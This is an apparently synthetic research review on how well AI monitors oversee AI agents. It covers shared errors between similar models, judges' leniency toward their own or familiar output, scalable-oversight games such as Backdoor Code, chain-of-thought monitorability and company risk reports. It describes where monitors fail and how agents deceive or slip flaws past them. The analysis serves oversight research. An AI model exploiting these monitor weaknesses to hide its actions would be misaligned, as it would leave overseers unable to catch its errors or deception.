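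To estimate missed mistakes from shared ones, we have to assume that a monitor misses the mistakes it would have made itself and catches the rest. Out of 100 mistakes by the agent, the independent monitor would then miss 10 and the similar one would miss 55. This assumption is crude. A monitor may catch a mistake it would have made itself, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. It may also miss a mistake it would never have made, for instance because the agent's explanation is persuasive.

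Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as a match. That makes similar models look worse as monitors than they are, because a monitor that wrongly expects C will still object when the agent wrongly answers B. Goel and colleagues therefore devised chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), which counts different wrong answers as disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its top choice. On a single question, agreement is the sum over the options of *p*₁ × *p*₂, and *o* is now the average of this over all questions. The chance level becomes

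*e* = *m*₁*m*₂ + (1 − *m*₁)(1 − *m*₂) × *r*,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and *r* is the average of 1/(number of options − 1). The last step is the same as before. If there are only two options and each model puts all its probability on one of them, CAPA equals error consistency.

A single similarity score can still omit what a monitor's operator needs to know. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) points out that equal CAPA values can come from very different correlations, and that pooling all items mixes errors on good items with errors on bad ones. Two models that both reject good work raise a false alarm, whereas bad work that both accept goes unnoticed.

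### Judges and the models that resemble them

Goel and colleagues tested whether judges favour models like themselves. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard problems in 14 subjects, once as multiple choice and once in free text. They applied CAPA to the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. The correlation between the scores a judge gave the models and its similarity to them averaged 0.84.

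Accuracy explains part of this correlation, because a more accurate model both deserves a higher score and tends to resemble a good judge. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 and statistically significant for all nine judges. It was 0.35 to 0.45 for the three largest judges, which have 70 billion parameters or more, so a stronger judge seems to reduce the effect without removing it. One of these, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51%, compared with 41% for the small Qwen model).

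A judge can be lenient towards similar models without favouring them. Without an answer key, it has to compare each answer with its own beliefs, so it will accept a wrong answer that it shares. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) isolated this mechanism by using one model's answers as the key for marking all the others. The judging model never saw the other models' work, so it could not recognise a style or an author. Even so, this method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same developer. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it gave no credit for right answers to questions the judge had got wrong.

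A monitor might be lenient toward a similar agent for at least three reasons. It may share the agent's ignorance, prefer text that looks familiar, or treat the agent's action as its own. These causes have different remedies, and the experiments with MMLU-Pro can't fully distinguish between the first two.

Goel and colleagues also studied weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model (the student) learns from labels produced by a weaker one (the supervisor). Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, the students' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the supervisors' average of 79.2%. The gain was larger where the two models were less similar (a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy). Some of the gain came from knowledge that the supervisor had and the student lacked. After this training, the student scored 42.2% on test items that the supervisor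 got right and that the student would have got wrong even after training on correct labels. A supervisor with the same knowledge as its student could not have contributed this part of the gain.

These are correlations. To show that similarity causes the leniency, researchers would need a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable, as Goel and colleagues acknowledge.

### Are stronger models failing more alike?

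Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same trend in a study of more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% for random choices, and 42% of the time on another, compared with 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often on wrong answers, but accuracy predicted agreement even between models with different developers and architectures.

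Question difficulty doesn't seem to be the main reason strong models make the same mistakes. If they failed only on the hardest questions, their failures would have to coincide, but Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity between models on harder questions.

Most of those models are now well out of date, but research from 2026 shows that newer models' mistakes also overlap a great deal. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured an average error correlation of 0.38 on MMLU-Pro among 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven developers, some of them older, when judging whether one sentence follows from another. By a standard formula, the nine are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on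 51 of 1,000 items, while independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The overlap extends beyond tests with fixed answers to forecasts of real events, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The correlation among human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

Multiple-choice tests may even hide the worst cases, in which every model fails. Chen gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. At least one model got each question right when options were given, but every model got the same ten wrong without them. Most of what a monitor reads, such as code or a report, is closer to the format without options.

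The high level of overlap is well established for models of 2026. It is plausible that the overlap is still growing with capability, but the evidence for this comes mainly from models of 2025 and earlier. Testing the trend requires questions that the strongest models still get wrong, and many benchmarks have few left. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, met this problem with 38 recent models, and Chen warns that nearly solved benchmarks inflate the correlation.

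### Familiar text

A judge may also prefer text that resembles its own. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several explanations, and a common one is that models give higher scores to text they can easily predict. A model can easily predict its own output and, somewhat less easily, the output of closely related models.

Researchers have struggled to measure this preference because a good model's answers may deserve the high scores it gives them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with reference scores used as a proxy for their real quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which checks whether a judge favours its own wrong answers more than the wrong answers of an equally capable peer. If it doesn't, the judge may just be unable to tell good answers from bad ones on hard questions. This test still leaves some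 doubt, since a model's own wrong answer is usually also the one it judges to be correct.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how models and outside judges ranked the same answers to medical questions. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the outside judges did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. The judges favoured answers from their own model family about as much as they favoured their own. Hiding who wrote each answer made little difference to the bias, which was about 8% smaller when the judges could see the names.

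In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), models made selections instead of writing text, so there was no style to recognise. The judges' preference for their own selections disappeared when they didn't know who had made them. The two results are consistent if familiar style explains much of the effect in the medical case, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

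If style causes the bias, hiding the agent's name won't fix it. *Beyond the Surface* reports that changing the style of the answers, or the data used in the judge's later training, can reduce the bias. A company could have another model rewrite the agent's report in a neutral style before the monitor reads it. For code, running tests avoids the problem because the results don't depend on the code's style.

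### When a model judges its own action

The AUROC scores of 0.99 and 0.89 come from Khullar and colleagues' study of self-attribution bias. They kept the action the same and changed only where it appeared. In the baseline, a user presented the action in a new conversation. In the other conditions, the model rated the action in the same reply that produced it or in answer to a follow-up question. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on software fixes, insecure code and computer tasks such as handling email.

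Models generally rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own. In one setting, Khullar and colleagues found that a model was five times more likely to approve a code patch with a known security problem when the patch appeared as its own. In an email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 after it had sent them itself. Shifts this large in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving models more room to reason did not reliably help.

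In the tests on software fixes, the bias mainly affected broken fixes, which a monitor most needs to catch. Models scored their broken fixes higher than they would have in a new conversation, but scored their working ones about the same. In a new conversation, the AUROC was 0.99, which means a broken fix scored higher than a working one about 1% of the time. This rose to 11% when the model rated the fix in the same reply that produced it, and to 8% when it rated the fix in answer to a follow-up question.

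In new conversations, telling a model who had written the code had little effect, usually moving the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Chae and colleagues, however, found that judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, regardless of who had made them. Their task had no correct answer, which may have given the label more influence than it has when a model can inspect code for faults.

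Developers can easily overlook this bias because they often test monitors on fixed sets of examples that other models or people wrote. Khullar and colleagues ran this kind of test by inserting another model's fixes into the conversation as if the monitor had written them. The AUROC was 0.99, as good as in a new conversation, but it was only 0.89 or 0.92 when models rated fixes they had written themselves. The test with another model's fixes therefore missed most of the bias.

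The difference also affects where a developer sets the approval threshold. Suppose a monitor gives other models' broken fixes about 4 out of 10, and the developer blocks everything below 6. If the monitor gives its own broken fixes a 7, they will all pass, despite excellent results in tests on other models' fixes. A meaningful test has to use work that the monitor has just produced, in the same format as in deployment.

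At least for the short tasks in this study, the company can fix this simply by moving the action into a new conversation before asking for a judgment. This takes somewhat more computation than a follow-up question, which can reuse computation from the agent's own run. The reviewers in the Claude Code team's process already work without the author's conversation, so they should largely avoid this bias, though they can still be ignorant of the same things as the author.

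### A copy or a different model of equal strength

Starting a new conversation prevents leniency from self-attribution, and a neutral style may reduce leniency from familiarity, but neither gives a monitor knowledge it lacks. To make up for missing knowledge, the monitor needs outside evidence, such as test results, or the company needs a monitor that makes different mistakes.

Chen's measurements suggest how much using a different model might help. On one benchmark, errors correlated at 0.80 between separate answers by the same model and at 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. If two models have equal error rates, this correlation equals error consistency, so it can be used in the earlier calculation. Suppose every model errs on 20% of items, roughly the rate for these models.

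| Monitor | Error correlation with the agent | Share of the agent's mistakes that the monitor shares |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the agent | 0.80 | 84% |
| Different model of similar accuracy | 0.42 | 54% |
| Model with independent errors | 0 | 20% |

If monitors miss what they would get wrong themselves, the copy catches 16% of the agent's mistakes and the different model catches 46%, still far short of the 80% that an independent monitor would catch.

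Choosing a monitor from another developer, rather than a different model from the same developer, does little to reduce shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models judge the same true and false claims, read their verdicts from their internal activations in two ways, and counted how often two models both accepted a false claim. With one method, pairs from different families had a lower error correlation than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but their rate of shared acceptance was only slightly lower (8.9% against 9.8%). With the other method, their rate was slightly higher (8.9% against 8.4%). Chen found a similarly small difference on MMLU-Pro, with an error correlation of 0.40 within families and 0.38 between them.

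Gorbett and colleagues explain this with a formula for the share of items on which both models fail:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the error rates and *ρ* is the error correlation. In the example with error rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, the share is 5.5%. Lowering the correlation to 0.4 reduces it to 4.6%. Halving the monitor's error rate instead, with the correlation still at 0.5, reduces it to 3.8%. So a company should be wary of accepting a weaker monitor for the sake of variety. When the candidates are equally accurate, however, the correlation is the main thing left to choose by.

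A developer's name is a rough guide to that correlation. Tieman and Markou use a finer one, measuring how well two models' answers to everyday prompts compress together, which indicates how similar the answers are in structure. Groups of five models that scored as diverse on this measure gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions by majority vote, compared with 12.7 for other groups of equally accurate models. The gain is modest, but selecting models this way requires no answer key.

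*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of a copy with a peer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. GPT-5.4, two Gemini models and a fresh copy of Claude then reviewed them. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of findings that were planted errors. With the same instructions, the Claude copy scored 28.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 32.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. The weakest outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the copy.

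Claude and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors. In the first round of reviews, they found 85 of the 150 errors between them, but both models found only 35 of these. Two reviews by Claude found 64. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as one by each model, so part of the benefit may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. The copy did better on code, and the outside models did better on tutorials.

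This is a small study by a single author, who could not check the records of Claude's reviews against its raw output. The scoring may have undercounted Claude's findings, because many of its reviews were in English while the answer key was in Korean. More importantly, though, the design probably favours the copy, because Claude planted these errors deliberately and so could recognise them as errors. A monitor in real use has to catch the mistakes that the agent didn't recognise, and a copy is much less likely to recognise those.

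The evidence therefore favours using a different model, rather than a copy of the agent, for a single review by a model as accurate as the agent. A copy is most useful when the monitor has to predict the agent's behaviour by running its policy. If the budget covers two reviews, at least one should come from a different model.

A company can also check for some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share a mistake. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both accepted, depending on the dataset. In the remaining cases, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which a company can't distinguish from a correct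 answer unless it knows which claim is true.

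## Measured oversight when monitor and agent are equally strong

An honest agent's errors can get past a similar monitor because the two can make the same mistakes. An agent may also deliberately try to get something past its monitor, and a few research groups have tested this with language models of varying strength. They need a measure of each model's general strength to tell whether the agent and monitor were equals, and they also need to know how well each model performs its role to predict which will win.

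### Separate ratings for monitor and agent

Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn wins and losses into a scale on which only differences matter. If *d* is the agent's rating minus the monitor's, the monitor wins with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

When the monitor and agent have equal ratings, the monitor wins half the time. Its win rate rises to 64% with a 100-point lead, 76% with a 200-point lead and 91% with a 400-point lead.

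Researchers usually use a published score to measure a model's general strength. On the website Chatbot Arena, people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and the site converts the votes into Elo ratings. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. Neither score measures skill at monitoring.

Two players can be equally strong and still have very unequal chances of winning. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models write programs for a counting game. Two players take turns raising a count by 1 to 4, and whoever says 21 wins. A perfect first player starts by saying 1. Whenever the opponent adds *k*, it adds 5 − *k*, bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and finally 21. So if both players are perfect, the first always wins.

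Monitoring and evading a monitor are different tasks, so Engels and colleagues gave every model a separate rating for each role. They expected each rating to stay low and flat while a model is too weak to play the role, rise linearly with general strength above some threshold, and level off once the model plays as well as the role allows. The ratings in the counting game roughly followed this pattern, with some deviations among the weaker models.

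The two lines can have different slopes, so a monitor's odds against an equally strong agent can change as both get stronger. Suppose the monitor's rating starts 200 points above the agent's, and each point of general strength adds half a point to the monitor's rating and a full point to the agent's. If both models gain 400 points of general strength, they remain equally strong, but the monitor's lead disappears and its chance of winning falls from 76% to 50%. After both gain another 400 points, it falls to 24%.

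### Four oversight games

Engels and colleagues then used four games that resemble oversight more closely. In Mafia, five villagers act as the monitors and try to identify one hidden opponent. In Debate, two models defend opposite answers to a question, and a judge reads their argument and tries to pick the right one. In Backdoor Code, the monitor reviews a program that may contain a hidden flaw. In Wargames, a role-play about an AI company, the monitor and the agent submit plans, and a third model decides what happens next. For each game, the researchers fitted lines to the results of many pairings.

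| Game | Monitor's rating as general strength rises | Agent's rating as general strength rises | Monitor's estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | rises faster | rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | rises | flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | rises slowly | rises faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | rises | mostly flat | 9.4% |

When the monitor and agent are equally strong, the monitor's chance of success depends on how far apart their fitted lines are at that level of strength. As both get stronger together, the monitor's position improves in Mafia, Debate and Wargames but worsens in Backdoor Code. In Backdoor Code, the monitor has the advantage among weaker models, but the lines cross, and above that point the agent has the advantage.

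That result is awkward for companies that use AI to review AI-written code, but the steep line for agents has a fairly reassuring explanation. Stronger agents were more likely to produce a flaw that worked, but no better at hiding a working flaw from the monitor. Once nearly every attempt works, agents can't improve further in this way, and the line should flatten.

The success rates in the last column come from a calculation that allows for several steps of oversight. A trusted monitor checks a somewhat stronger model, that model monitors a stronger one, and so on up to the agent, and every step has to succeed. In one of the paper's examples, the agent is 500 points stronger than the monitor in general and rated 300 points higher in the game, and each side's game rating rises one point for every point of general strength. By the Elo formula, the monitor would beat an agent of its own strength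 76% of the time, but this agent only 15% of the time. With one intermediate model, each step succeeds 43% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds 18% of the time. A second intermediate model lowers this to 16%, because the higher success rate at each step doesn't make up for having another step that can fail.

The figures at a gap of 400 already use the best number of steps, so a single monitor facing the agent directly would do no better. In Debate, a judge that picked a side at random would be right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than chance.

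The lines for Debate and Wargames suggest that in some games, successful oversight may depend on how strong the monitor is, rather than on whether it is as strong as the agent. If a stronger agent plays no better than a weaker one, the monitor loses nothing when the agent becomes stronger than it, but a weak monitor will do badly even against an agent of its own strength. This makes sense in Debate, because the two debaters work against each other and an improvement in both largely cancels out. On one of the four sets of questions, however, judges of all strengths did about equally well.

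The 10% figure for Backdoor Code is somewhat doubtful. In the games the models played, even the strongest agents did not clearly win more than half the time against the weakest monitors. A 10% success rate for the monitor must therefore come from extending the lines beyond the pairings in the data, which assumes that the lines never flatten. The slopes are better evidence than the percentages, but they describe models from early 2025 and before, such as GPT-4o, and nobody has shown where today's models would fall on these lines.

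### Whether a stronger agent is harder to read

The monitors in these games judged what the agent did or said. A monitor that can also read the agent's chain of thought may do better if the reasoning reveals what led to the answer, a property researchers call monitorability. Monitorability could rise with capability, since a more capable agent might explain its reasoning better, or fall, since the agent might need to write less of it down.

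In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) followed two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, while training made them better at maths, code, science and following instructions. The reward depended only on correct answers and format. The monitor was a 32-billion-parameter model that stayed the same throughout, so only the agent's strength changed. In most tests, the researchers added a hint to a question, and the monitor had to judge from the agent's chain of thought whether the hint had influenced the answer.

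The monitor's score was its detection rate multiplied by the share of harmless cases it correctly left alone, a measure taken from earlier work by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI. A monitor that flags cases at random scores at most 0.25, which it gets by flagging half of them. The best average scores were 0.639 for the larger agent and 0.566 for the smaller one. If the two factors were equal, 0.639 would mean a detection rate of 80% with false alarms in 20% of harmless cases, and 0.566 would mean about 75% and 25%.

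Capability and monitorability were only weakly related, and the direction of the relationship varied. As the smaller agent's ability increased, the monitor's score tended to rise in maths but often fell in other subjects. For the larger agent, the score tended to fall in maths and rise in code. Training on maths alone raised the average score by 0.11 in the first 300 steps. The score then fell by 0.04, although the agents' ability kept improving. Training that included instruction-following tasks gave the best results.

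So a company can't assume that its agent will become either easier or harder to monitor as it improves. Harder tasks consistently had lower monitorability, which is worrying because companies tend to give their strongest agents the hardest tasks. Xiong and colleagues also traced the gains mainly to narrower, more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt, not to answers that depended more on the written reasoning. A monitor that relies on the reasoning may therefore have gained less than its score suggests.

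Xiong and colleagues treat monitorability as a property of the agent, independent of the monitor's ability. This is convenient for studying training, but every score still comes from a particular monitor, and theirs had at least eight times as many parameters as the agent. A monitor the same size as the agent might have missed much of what the larger one could read.

### One small monitor, three sellers

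*Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) tested a small monitor on agents of its own size and larger. The agent plays a seller who is negotiating the price of a used car and knows, unlike the buyer, that the transmission is failing. The monitor, a Qwen model with about 2 billion parameters, reads the seller's private reasoning and its message, and warns the buyer if the message conceals something important. The sellers were a Qwen model of the same size as the monitor, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, and Kimi K2.6, another large model. Each combination of models played 100 negotiations.

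The warnings made buyers walk away more often, but the weaker buyers often still accepted a bad deal because they couldn't turn a warning into a reasonable counter-offer. A monitor's success can therefore depend as much on who receives its alerts as on the monitor itself.

The researchers checked the monitor's accuracy by labelling 60 of its alerts, 20 for each seller, as true or false. This gives the share of alerts that were right, but not a detection rate or a false-positive rate, because nobody examined the messages that raised no alert. The sellers had also been instructed to conceal the defect, so a monitor that raised an alert after every message could have scored well. The monitor judged each message without any memory of earlier ones, so it couldn't learn a seller's habits.

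*Interactive Monitoring* (Shan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied monitors that could question an agent as it worked. It found less unwanted behaviour in all six pairings where the monitor scored below the agent on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The researchers caution that the index measures general capability, not skill at monitoring.

### Monitoring inside a company

There is much less evidence from real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses, among other things, whether misaligned models could cause a catastrophe. It describes automated monitors that review the work of Anthropic's models after the fact, and other measures, such as reviews of pull requests, that can block an action. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic considers it likely that catastrophic harm would be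 mitigated if the misalignment is known, but only somewhat likely if it is unknown and pervasive. Anthropic's report also includes a review of its risk assessment by Claude, which is itself an Anthropic model.

METR's external review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers did not have the level of access that Anthropic later described in an announcement about independent evaluators.

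This was a fairly light review of a document, and the reviewers did not test the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its feedback led to only minor changes, none of them to the conclusions. A review like this can examine a company's argument, but it can't measure how many violations the company's monitors miss. To measure that, outsiders would have to run the monitors on cases where they already know the right answer.

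The commentary also mentions that, in the report's section on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. A screening system that isn't running raises no alerts, and for a while that can look the same as good behaviour.

### Instructed agents, few equal pairings and rare events

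Most of the agents in these experiments misbehaved because they were told to. Engels and colleagues prompted their agents to deceive, the car sellers had instructions to hide the defect, and Shan and colleagues assigned their agents a hidden objective, which they say does not show how often deployed models would form one. Giving agents these instructions lets researchers know exactly what the monitor should find. But such agents may be easier for a monitor that is a copy of them to catch than agents whose bad behaviour comes from training, because a copy that hasn't received the prompt has no reason to go along with the behaviour, while it would share any tendency that is in the weights.

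Few of the pairings were between equally strong models. Pairings are usually analysed with Elo ratings, which give a model one score as a monitor, whoever the agent is. If a model monitored every agent well except its own copy, that weakness would hardly affect its rating. The direct results for a single pair are too noisy to show such a weakness reliably. In Wargames, each pair played 50 games, so an observed success rate of 50% could easily be off by 14 percentage points either way. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists scaling laws for automated monitors among the organisation's aims, and good scaling laws would need many more matches between equals.

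Rare events are the largest omission. Suppose an agent commits a serious violation in one task out of 10,000, and its monitor detects 80% of violations with a false-positive rate of 20%. In a million tasks, the monitor catches 80 of the 100 violations but also raises about 200,000 false alarms, so only one alert in 2,500 is real. If people can read 50 alerts a week and pick them at random, they will find a real one about once a year.

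A monitor that detects only 64% of violations but never raises a false alarm gets the same score of 0.64 on the measure that Xiong and colleagues use. In the same million tasks, it would give people 64 alerts, all of them real. When violations are rare, the false-positive rate therefore matters far more than a combined score suggests. A monitor can also rank its alerts so that people read the most suspicious first, which would help a great deal if the ranking is good.

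Confirming that a monitor's false-positive rate is low enough takes a lot of data. With a detection rate of 80%, half of the alerts would be real if the monitor raised a false alarm on one in 12,500 harmless tasks. To be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than that, a company would have to run the monitor on about 37,500 harmless tasks without a false alarm.
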